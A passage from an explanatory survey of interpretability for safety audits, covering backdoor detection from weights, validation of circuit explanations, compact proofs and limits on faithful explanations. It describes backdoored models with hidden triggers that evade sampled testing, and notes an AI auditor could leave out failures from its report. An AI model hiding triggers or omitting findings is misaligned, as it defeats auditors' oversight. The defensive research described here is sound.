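The researchers also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra had to distinguish a malicious adapter, which made the model lie or run a scam, from a harmless one, which might make it talk as if to a child. Astra was right in 23 of 32 cases. When the malicious behaviour appeared only after a trigger keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. No model identified the trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any of these experiments.

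The information may still be in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that a fixed statistical formula can rank one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary without running the model. If so, Astra failed because it read raw numbers as text, and a language model might do better with a program that prepares the numbers first.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried this on Gemma 3 270M. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the model write code that sends its requests to the wrong internet address. A script subtracted the original model's weights from the new version's and produced a one-page list of the tokens that the difference affected most. One row showed that the new version favoured "invalid" in place of "test", the ending of the correct addresses. A language model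 then read the page and a short statement of what the new version was supposed to change.

It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the wrong address in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. In Bulut's earlier test, a language model that analysed the weights with its own code did far worse, catching only 2 of 17 backdoored models when given one model at a time. When given each backdoored model with its clean twin, it picked the right one in all 17 pairs. Auditors rarely have a clean twin, so the single-model result is more relevant.

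However, Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short rule-based script given the same page. The method also caught none of 48 backdoored adapters. When the language model was instead shown how the two versions' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks without the trigger phrase, it caught 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters, using only twelve runs of the models.

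## How is a reconstruction checked against the original?

The Python translations of Astra's Breakout network chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the Turing researchers checked. This is the weakest kind of test, because it compares only outputs. A stricter test changes something inside the network and checks whether the reconstruction predicts the effect. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. But several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same test, even a strict one.

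### Comparing answers

The match rate depends on what counts as one input. Huang and colleagues count each whole string as one input, rather than each position, which makes a high match rate harder to reach. If a program agrees with the transformer 99.9% of the time at each position, independently of the others, it matches on only 86% of 150-position strings (0.999^150), below their 90% threshold.

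A match rate also ignores confidence, which KL divergence measures:

KL = p1·ln(p1/q1) + p2·ln(p2/q2) + …

The p's are the original's probabilities for each possible answer, and the q's are the reconstruction's. KL divergence is zero only if all the probabilities match. Suppose the original gives 60% to "a" and 40% to "b", while the reconstruction gives 99% and 1%. Their top answers match, but the KL divergence is 1.18, which is large. If the original gives 51% and 49% and the reconstruction 49% and 51%, the top answers differ, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. Huang and colleagues use KL divergence to guide their pruning and the match rate to judge the result.

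Both measures depend on which inputs people test. If the inputs are independent random draws and the true mismatch rate is p, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n draws is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. If we saw no mismatch in 49,189 such draws, we could say with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is at most about 0.006%, or one state in 16,000.

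However, states from actual play are not independent draws. The ball and paddle move only a little between consecutive states, so each state has many near copies, and a game can repeat the same cycle of moves. If the states within a game were so similar that each game counted as a single draw, 100 games would give a bound of only about 3%, no matter how many states they contained.

Even with independent draws, the bound applies only to the distribution they came from. Suppose a language model has a hidden trigger that occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts. A random sample of 49,189 prompts would have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so a reconstruction that left out the trigger would almost certainly match every time. The 0.006% bound would still be correct for ordinary prompts, since one in 10 million is far below it, but it wouldn't cover prompts from an attacker who knows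 the trigger and can use it every time.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Two accounts of a network can agree on every input and still describe different steps. An interchange intervention can often tell them apart. The following example simplifies a network from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1:

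h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)
h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
y = |h1 + h2 − h3 − h4|

The network outputs "yes" if y is 0 and "no" otherwise. According to account A, it checks whether x1 equals x2 and whether x3 equals x4, then outputs "yes" if the two checks have the same result. According to account B, it does the same but compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. Both accounts match the network's output on all 16 inputs, because both procedures output "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even.

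To test them, we run the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), and a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0). It outputs "no" for both. In the source run, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. We then rerun the base input, but overwrite h1 and h2 with these values. Now y = |1 + 0 − 0 − 1| = 0, and the output changes to "yes".

Account A predicts this. If h1 and h2 hold the result of the first check, that result now comes from the source and is "different". The second check, on the base input, also gives "different", so the two agree. A supporter of account B might claim that h1 and h2 hold the comparison of x1 with x3. That comparison is "different" in the source, but x2 and x4 are the same in the base, so account B wrongly predicts "no".

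Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the predicted answer. Here, account A scores 100% on all 256 pairs.

In a trained network, one variable is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some entries in this list and convert it back into activations. Distributed alignment search finds the map, usually a rotation, by training it to make the predictions come true. Geiger and colleagues report that for a network trained on a version of the task above, no set of neurons matched account A's variables, but a rotation revealed them.

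Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also replaces activations with values from other inputs, but checks that the answer stays the same when the explanation implies it should. According to account A, h1 and h2 affect y only by indicating whether the first pair is equal. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), we can therefore take h1 and h2 from any other input whose first pair differs, such as (0, 1, 1, 1), which changes them from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. We take h3 and h4 from a third input whose second pair is equal, and y is still 1. Account A passes if we do this for many inputs and the network performs as well as before. If the account falsely claimed that the second pair doesn't matter, we could take h3 and h4 from any input, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

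Scrubbing also randomises the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, whereas an interchange intervention leaves them alone and can miss their influence. But a high score is not always informative, because an explanation in which no two inputs are interchangeable leaves nothing to swap and passes automatically.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for circuits in their 2023 study of how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about Ann and Tom. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model does. It is complete if deleting any group of its components has about the same effect in the circuit as in the full model. It is minimal if every component affects performance, at least once some of the others are deleted.

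Completeness is meant to catch backup components. Suppose a network's output is max(u, v), and neurons u and v always have the same value. A circuit with only u is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, because deleting u breaks the circuit while the full network still gets the same output from v. The circuit with both neurons is complete. It is also minimal, because each neuron matters once the other is gone. Wang and colleagues found similar backups in GPT-2 Small. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name, other heads partly took over.

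Completeness is also the hardest criterion to check. A circuit with 30 components has more than a billion possible groups to delete, so researchers can try only some. Results on all three criteria depend on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues showed for faithfulness.

### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test whether a method gives correct explanations by trying it on networks whose mechanism they already know, such as the transformers that Tracr compiles. The results so far are mixed. Miller and colleagues' three search programs recovered a compiled circuit once the ablations matched, but Olah's transcoder produced a neuron that the known layer did not have.

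A network with random weights is also a useful test, because it has learned no algorithm and a good method should find none. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier searches for aligned variables sometimes scored above chance on such networks.

These benchmarks test a method, so they don't show that a particular explanation of another network is correct. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) also point out that existing benchmarks cover specific methods or artificial tasks, which makes it hard to compare different kinds of explanation.

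### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

If a network has few enough possible inputs, we can prove how accurate it is by trying all of them. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with the size of the input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed that explaining how the network works can make the proof much shorter.

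Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average. Each model has a single attention head, which the researchers found gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 40 times as much attention as 37. An input of 40 and three 39s is harder, because 40 gets only a little more than half of the attention.

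The explanation helps by showing which inputs are difficult. In the input 12, 30, 50, 20, for example, the last number has a special role because the model gives its answer there. Gross and colleagues proved that if the model is right on all the related inputs that contain only 50, 20 and either 12 or 30, it is also right on this input. They also showed that order has little influence, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of trying each one. It then needs to consider only combinations of three numbers, of which there are 64^3, or about 262,000.

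To reduce this to pairs of numbers, the proof uses the fact that attention hardly depends on the last number. It groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case within the group. If the worst case might fail, the proof counts the whole group as wrong.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
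| Pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing computation further lowers the guaranteed accuracy much more, and some short proofs guarantee only 0.0003%.

These guarantees hold even if the explanation is wrong, because the mathematical part of each proof applies to any network of this design. A poor explanation only leads to a low guarantee. Since the correct answer is always the maximum, the 95.3% guarantee also means that the program "output the largest number" matches the network on at least that share of all possible inputs. This guarantee does not depend on sampling, unlike the 0.006% bound for Breakout.

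This suggests using the guarantee to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found some support for the idea. Proofs that simplified the attention scores to a single pattern gave higher guarantees for models in which that pattern was more dominant. But the guarantee also depends on the skill of the proof's writer. Suppose a proof needs the lowest possible value of f + g. If f is 0 when g is 10 and f is 10 when g is 0, the sum is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. Tracking how such terms vary together, to the extent that this took little compute, raised the guarantee of the pairs proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

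The main obstacle is the part of a network that nobody can explain. In these models, the main pattern in the attention scores is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Ignoring the rest hardly affects the model's answers, but a proof must account for it. To save computation, Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the scores separately, and then had to assume that the errors combine in the most harmful way. This made the bound on the error so much larger than the actual error that the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

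This happens because a proof has to allow for all the errors having the same sign unless it can show that the signs vary. If we add 10,000 errors of 0.01, the total is typically about 1 when the signs are random, but 100 when they are all the same. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel. They suggest that future work might accept an argument about the typical case, which would no longer be a guarantee.

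### Later work on proofs

Researchers have since used proofs to compare rival explanations. Two teams had studied the same networks, trained on group operations (a family of mathematical operations that includes adding hours on a clock), and proposed conflicting mechanisms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned both explanations, and a new one, into proofs of accuracy. It argues that the two earlier explanations do not fully account for the networks' behaviour.

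People still have to write such proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck for larger models. It suggests deriving proofs from crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. The same procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof could then work for any model that has a crosscoder.

So far, researchers can prove only more limited claims about language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders on inputs with the same meaning but different wording. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the strongest features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would have approved a request that should have been refused.

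They then used formal verification to bound how far a layer and its stand-in can differ. For each layer, they enclosed the activations from many rewordings of a sentence in a continuous region. A verifier proved an upper limit on the difference anywhere in that region, and a search for bad cases showed how large the difference can actually get. In GPT-2, both the proven limit and the largest difference found grew in later layers, so the verifier's weakness alone doesn't explain the poor results there. Training an autoencoder with the verifier's bound as part of its objective reduced the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

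Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of the smallest rewordings. The proofs also treat each layer separately. The verifier could not track a set of inputs through the whole model, so there is no guarantee yet that the small differences stay small from layer to layer.

### Many explanations for one small network

All these tests would be easier to interpret if only one explanation could pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checks whether this is so on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic can compute this in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

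The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 circuits within it that reproduce its answers perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. When the researchers started from the algorithm instead, they tested only two of the 56 ways they had listed to write the function. Both had perfect interchange accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 places.

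As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because fewer neurons were free. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the interpretations to one. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

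Méloux and colleagues concede that language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who relies on this should explain why the problem would disappear. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. That seems reasonable if the explanations make the same predictions, but many of these don't. They place the same step in different neurons, so they give different predictions for what editing those neurons would do.

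Later papers describe similar gaps in the theory. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and algorithm can have more than one alignment map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

### When the map does the work

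A flexible alignment map makes the problem much worse. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without limits on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, mainly that each layer's activations preserve all the information about the input. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set new activations that produce that answer. The alignment succeeds because the map itself carries out the algorithm, regardless of how the network solves the task.

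In experiments, this worked even for networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. With a flexible map, models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

Geiger and colleagues reply that such a network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the swaps control its output. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network does on new inputs, which an artificial map is unlikely to do. One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data.

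*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that limiting the map to linear functions does not completely solve the problem. Suppose a language model is given an extra neuron whose value is −3 if a sentence is about a man and +3 if it is about a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1).

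Now suppose the map treats the diagonal between these two directions as one variable, and we copy that variable's value from "the woman" into "the man". The two sentences differ by 6 along the useless neuron. Copying along the diagonal splits this difference equally, adding 3 to both directions. The verb direction moves from −1 to 2, and the model writes "the man are". The test suggests that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although it does not.

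The researchers found the same effect in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They tested one explanation that people had taken seriously, which was that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. The swaps often worked, including on sums the researchers had kept out of training. But when they deleted the two directions the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. They could also use the supposed carry variable to change answers by amounts other than 10.

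The researchers acknowledge that the deletion test is not conclusive, because a model can compensate for missing parts. In an older dispute about whether such results are illusions, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that a swap can combine a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues answered that a real variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using them is not necessarily a mistake. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object instead that the map joins two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation, though they concede that it is hard to define exactly when this is the case.

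## Why can a faithful description fail to explain?

A description of a network can be correct in every detail and still be useless to the reader. The extreme case is a complete record of the computation. For the two-neuron network that computes absolute values, the record for one input is a single line of arithmetic. For a language model with 7 billion weights, it contains roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, and nobody who read them would learn why the model refused a request or how it would respond to a slightly different one.

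### What the full record lacks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation". It exists for every network and input, and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. The records for all possible inputs together form the brute-force proof that took 2^47 operations for a network that finds the largest of four numbers.

To show what is wrong with it, they draw criteria for good explanations from four accounts in the philosophy of science, and check the record against each. These are the main ones:

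| Criterion | What it asks of an explanation | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the observations | Yes |
| Precision | It rules out most other outcomes | Yes |
| Falsifiability | A test could prove it wrong | Yes |
| Causal mechanism | It gives every step from cause to effect | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradictions | Yes |
| Unification | It accounts for many observations together | No |
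| Simplicity | It compresses what it describes | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new observations | No |
| Being hard to vary | Its details can't change without spoiling it | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | No |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a good explanation should above all be simple, fruitful and hard to vary, and the record has none of these qualities.

"Hard to vary" comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who illustrates it with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and the Australian summer refutes it. But we could replace Demeter with another grieving god and get the same prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because every part of it is needed. A network's record is more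 like the myth, because we could usually change any single weight a little without affecting how well the network performs. The record therefore doesn't show which of its billions of details matter.

Whether a faithful description is fruitful depends on what we count as the explanation. We can't use the record for one input to predict the output for another, but we can use the weights to predict the output for any input by running the network. Given enough time, a person could do this with pencil and paper, and would understand the network no better afterwards. Simulatability, a person's ability to predict a model's output from its description, is therefore a useful measure only if the person can do so without carrying out the whole computation.

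*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by the same two researchers, describes the problem using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. We know practically everything about a neural network's implementation, but we usually want to know its algorithm, such as "find the last place where this token occurred and copy what came next".

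Compression helps to get from one level to the other, but it isn't enough. A zip file, the paper's example, is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Researchers also disagree about how to measure simplicity. They can use the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures may rank two explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open problem.

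### A limit on short and exact descriptions

There may be no description of a whole language model that is both exact and short. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions can't all hold together: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, the explanation is completely faithful, and a person can understand it. Because the last condition is hard to define, they require only that the explanation be short, since a person couldn't understand it otherwise.

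The theorem needs three definitions:

- The Kolmogorov complexity C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. A string of "01" repeated a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A typical random string has a complexity close to its own length.
- The perplexity of an answer is 1/Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives to the answer y. Here it applies to the whole answer, not to one token. Good performance means low perplexity on the right answers.
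- An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the AI's probability for every possible answer, as precisely as anyone likes.

If e has |e| characters of at most L bits each, then

log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + L·|e| + 2·log₂(L·|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

In words, the AI's surprise at the right answer plus the length of the explanation can't be much less than the complexity of the right answer. The constant c depends on the interpreter, but not on the AI, the question or the answer. The inequality also holds when averaged over all the questions and right answers in an environment.

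The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Because e is completely faithful, a program can calculate the probability of every possible answer from it. The program puts the answers in a fixed order and gives each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. We can then identify an answer by naming a point within its stretch. This takes about log₂(1/Q) bits, plus a few for rounding, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 needs about three bits before rounding. The explanation, these bits and a fixed decoding routine together make up a program that outputs y, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

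For example, suppose the shortest program for the right answer has 1,000 bits, and the AI gives that answer a probability of 2^−200. Identifying the answer takes 200 bits, so the explanation has to supply most of the other 800 (at least 781 bits, ignoring the constant, or 112 characters at 7 bits each).

Suzuki and Wang argue that their result also covers explanations of a network's internals, because we can count the activations as part of the output.

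### How long is too long?

A network's weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, but there are too many for a person to read or remember in practice. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. An average reader of English reads 238 words a minute, or about 4 billion bits a year without breaks, so reading the weights once would take about 14 years. Remembering them is even less realistic, since the record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

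These figures show that the weights are too long to read, but they don't rule out a shorter exact description that someone could read. The theorem addresses that question without giving a number, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. If a short program could produce the right answers, their complexity would be low and the theorem would rule out nothing of interest. Suzuki and Wang think such a program is unlikely, since nobody could generate good text before large models existed. That is reasonable evidence, but they present their claim as a hypothesis.

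"Complex environment" also has a narrower meaning in the theorem than in ordinary speech. The theorem requires a long explanation only when the right answers are complex and the AI gets them right anyway. If the answers are complex only because they are random, like dice rolls, the AI can't predict them. Its surprise then accounts for their complexity, and the explanation can be short. The explanation can also be short when the environment's rules are complicated. Suppose the world follows a simple rule, except that one enormously complicated answer is very slightly more common than the rule implies. An exact description of this world has to include that answer, but an AI that just follows the simple rule does almost perfectly and has a short exact description.

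For a single question, the required length is modest. An answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can store the answer and print it. For a 500-word reply, the minimum length set by the theorem for explaining the model's behaviour on that question is therefore at most about 500 words, which anyone can read. But a description of the whole model has to work for every question, and we can apply the same proof to a long list of questions at once. Suppose a model reliably recalls 100 million unrelated facts, each taking 20 bits to specify. Any exact description of the model then needs about 2 billion bits, or half a year of non-stop reading.

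But most of that description would be a list of facts. A telephone directory is also too long to memorise, yet everyone understands how it works. A model could in principle consist of a short, clear procedure and a huge table. The theorem would still apply, but a person could understand everything except the individual entries. Suzuki and Wang show that their bound can exceed a bound based on randomness alone, using an environment where the right answer is always the same incompressible string. A good AI has to store the string and an exact explanation has to include it, but there is little to understand beyond the fact that the AI always outputs it.

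We don't know whether real language models divide so neatly into procedures and facts. Their procedures may also be long, and we can't use the theorem to work out how much of the length comes from each.

### Short descriptions that explain nothing

A short, faithful description of a model can fail to explain how the model works. For example, a small transformer might learn to sort numbers from lists that its training script generates at random. The script and its random seed are a completely faithful explanation by Suzuki and Wang's definition, provided the arithmetic is reproducible, because an interpreter can rerun the training and obtain the same weights. The script might have only a few thousand characters, and any programmer could read it, but it doesn't show how the model sorts. The definition allows this because it puts no limit on how long the interpreter runs. Suzuki and Wang mention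 running time as a direction for future work.

The theorem also leaves open how short an almost faithful explanation can be. Complete faithfulness means getting every probability right to any number of decimal places, which hardly anyone needs. *A Mathematical Philosophy* makes the related point that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept errors that would be unacceptable in a guarantee.

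A statement about one aspect of a model can be both short and exact, such as "This controller never takes the second action", an example from the networks that Chang and colleagues converted. The theorem doesn't rule out such a statement, because it doesn't determine the model's other outputs and so isn't a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. That seems right for explanations of whole models, as long as nobody takes "incomplete" to mean "inexact".

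### Explanations of a hundred megabytes

Even an explanation of a single decision can be far too long to read, as Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. They explain a classifier's decision by giving a condition on the inputs that guarantees the same decision. In their smallest example, three inputs between 0 and 4 feed two neurons:

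h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)
h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The network chooses class 1 if h1 is at least 4·h2, and class 2 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so it chooses class 1. Whenever x2 ≤ x1 + x3, the second neuron, h2, stays at 0 and the network chooses class 1. This condition is therefore an exact explanation of the decision for (1, 1, 3), and it also covers many other inputs.

For larger networks, the program starts from one input and has a logic solver prove that the network can't put it in any other class. It then extracts a more general condition from the proof. VeriX, an earlier tool, works out how far it can relax each feature of the input separately, so it can't express a relation between features such as x2 ≤ x1 + x3. On images of handwritten digits, its explanations allowed only a few isolated pixels to turn black, while the new method's allowed much larger changes.

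VeriX's explanations take up a few kilobytes, while those of Kolárik and colleagues can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes each. Their main experiments used networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons. The largest network has about 189,000 weights, which fit into less than one megabyte in the usual 32-bit format, so an explanation of one decision can be a hundred times as large as the entire network. Reading 100 megabytes of text at the reading speed above would take about two months without a break.

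The Suzuki–Wang theorem doesn't require these explanations to be nearly this long, because they cover only part of a network's behaviour. Much of the length seems to come from the method. When Kolárik and colleagues fixed each neuron as on or off, according to its state for the original input, the formulas for images were usually smaller than when the solver allowed either state. The formulas with fixed neurons also covered more variations of the digits.

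Kolárik and colleagues reply that size does not make their explanations less interpretable, because other programs can process them. For example, a program can use the formula to produce, within seconds, a version of the digit that shows how much each pixel can darken without changing the decision. This picture is informative, but it is only one of the countless images the formula covers, and the person looking at it has not read the formula. Similarly, the 16-million-line program for finding the most frequent letter became readable only after pruning reduced it to three lines.

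### Tests with people

Length is only a stand-in for understanding. Researchers can also test understanding directly by asking people to predict a model's output or spot its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) did both in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and participants saw either how it worked or only its predictions.

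Participants who could see the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. Participants who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them, even though the model amounts to a short sum. Making a model easier to simulate can therefore fail to make its errors easier to detect, and an auditor needs to detect errors at least as much as to simulate the model.

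Hase and Bansal tested five ways of explaining classifiers of text and tabular data in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). People had to predict a classifier's output on new inputs, or how its output would change when an input changed. Only two methods clearly helped, each in one kind of test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, so a reader's feeling of understanding is poor evidence of actual understanding.

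Exact logical rules also failed to explain an agent's behavior reliably in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023). The researchers gave 62 people a set of formal rules for an agent playing capture the flag, and asked whether the rules would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. On average, people were right 45% of the time. They did significantly better on rules that worked than on rules that didn't, because they tended to approve whatever they saw. Participants who already knew formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence.

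All three studies used models or rules far simpler than a language model, so people are unlikely to do better with a circuit of several hundred neurons. But most participants had little time and no tools, while a professional auditor could spend weeks on one circuit and run experiments on it. In 2026, some researchers gave simulation tests to language models instead of people. Tigges and colleagues had a language model use written descriptions to predict when neurons would fire, and Mehta and colleagues had a fresh session of Claude rebuild networks from descriptions of at most 200 words. These tests show that the descriptions contain useful information, but not that a person could use it.

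### Concepts that people don't have

A short description of a network could still make no sense to us if the network relies on concepts that people lack. *A Mathematical Philosophy* calls a concept "alien" if a network uses it and nobody can translate it into human terms. If a model relied mostly on alien concepts, even perfect tools would only find parts that no one could name.

The paper proposes a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that would rule this out. According to its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. According to its weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture is inspired by the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough memory and time. Perhaps any sufficiently general mind can likewise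 understand any other of a similar kind.

The paper offers no argument that the conjecture is true, and says so, but it does argue that interpretability research depends on at least the weak form. The analogy with computers is not very reassuring, because a person who works through the straightforward explanation with pencil and paper is imitating the network, which isn't the same as understanding it. The conjecture is compatible with the Suzuki–Wang theorem only because it lets us leave out whatever isn't important, and nobody has a formal account of what counts as important.

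Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a network's concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for patterns in the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human. The researchers selected concepts that seemed new to human chess and that another network could learn. They then gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions afterwards.

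Four players are a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice. The grandmasters also already knew far more about the game than most people do. But the experiment suggests that people can learn part of a network's knowledge from good examples, even if nobody can write that knowledge down exactly.

### Letting an AI system do the reading

A computer can load 56 billion bits in seconds. An AI system could therefore study a description that is too long for people to read and answer their questions about it. Whether people would then understand the network or just have to trust the AI system depends on what they can check.

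The constant c in the Suzuki–Wang theorem accounts for the length of the interpreter, the program that turns the explanation back into the AI's behaviour. If the interpreter is a large AI system, c can be billions of bits, and the theorem no longer rules out a short explanation. In the extreme case, the interpreter already contains a copy of the model, and the explanation is just the model's name. The information is then in the interpreter, where the person still can't read it.

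Something similar happens in less extreme cases. A 200-word description is enough for Claude partly because Claude already knows the standard algorithms, and a person who knows them too could understand it. But if an AI system's summary relies on background that a person lacks, it may be clear to another AI system and meaningless to that person.

*A Mathematical Philosophy* compares a model that gives only predictions to an oracle. We can believe an oracle because it has usually been right, or because we know how it came about, but not because of what it tells us. An AI system that reads a network and reports "this one is safe" is in the same position, so to decide whether to trust the network, we have to decide whether to trust the system that read it.

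Explanations from current AI readers call for some caution, because they can be wrong even when part of the answer is right. GPT-6 Astra could pick out a poisoned model but probably misidentified its trigger, and Claude found a real "dark green" feature in an image classifier but labelled it "frog". In both cases, only someone who already knew the truth could tell which part was right.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find, so people can verify them without trusting the AI system that produced them. If the system claims that a network fails on a certain input, anyone with access can run the network on that input. If it supplies a formal proof, a small program can check every step, even if the proof fills a hundred megabytes. The person then only has to understand the statement it proves and trust the checker.

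Neither kind of check reveals what the AI system left out. A report could list three genuine failures and omit a fourth. If the AI system also decides which facts about the network are important, the person has to rely on its judgement about a record that is too long for them to search. People can make that decision themselves by choosing a property first and asking the AI system for a proof or a counterexample, but only if they can state the property precisely.

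## What does this add to a safety audit?

A safety auditor could use a network's internals to prove that a certain failure can't happen, to find a problem nobody thought to test for, or to build a readable model to deploy in the network's place. Proofs give the firmest results, but so far they cover only small networks and narrow questions. Researchers have found hidden problems in large language models by looking inside them, though failing to find a problem this way is weak evidence that none exists. Deploying a readable replacement for a large model is still only a proposal.

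### Proving what fixes a decision

An exact description of a network can rule out a failure for every input in a stated set, whereas testing can only reveal failures. Decision trees have ruled out failures this way for small controllers, as have compact proofs for small transformers.

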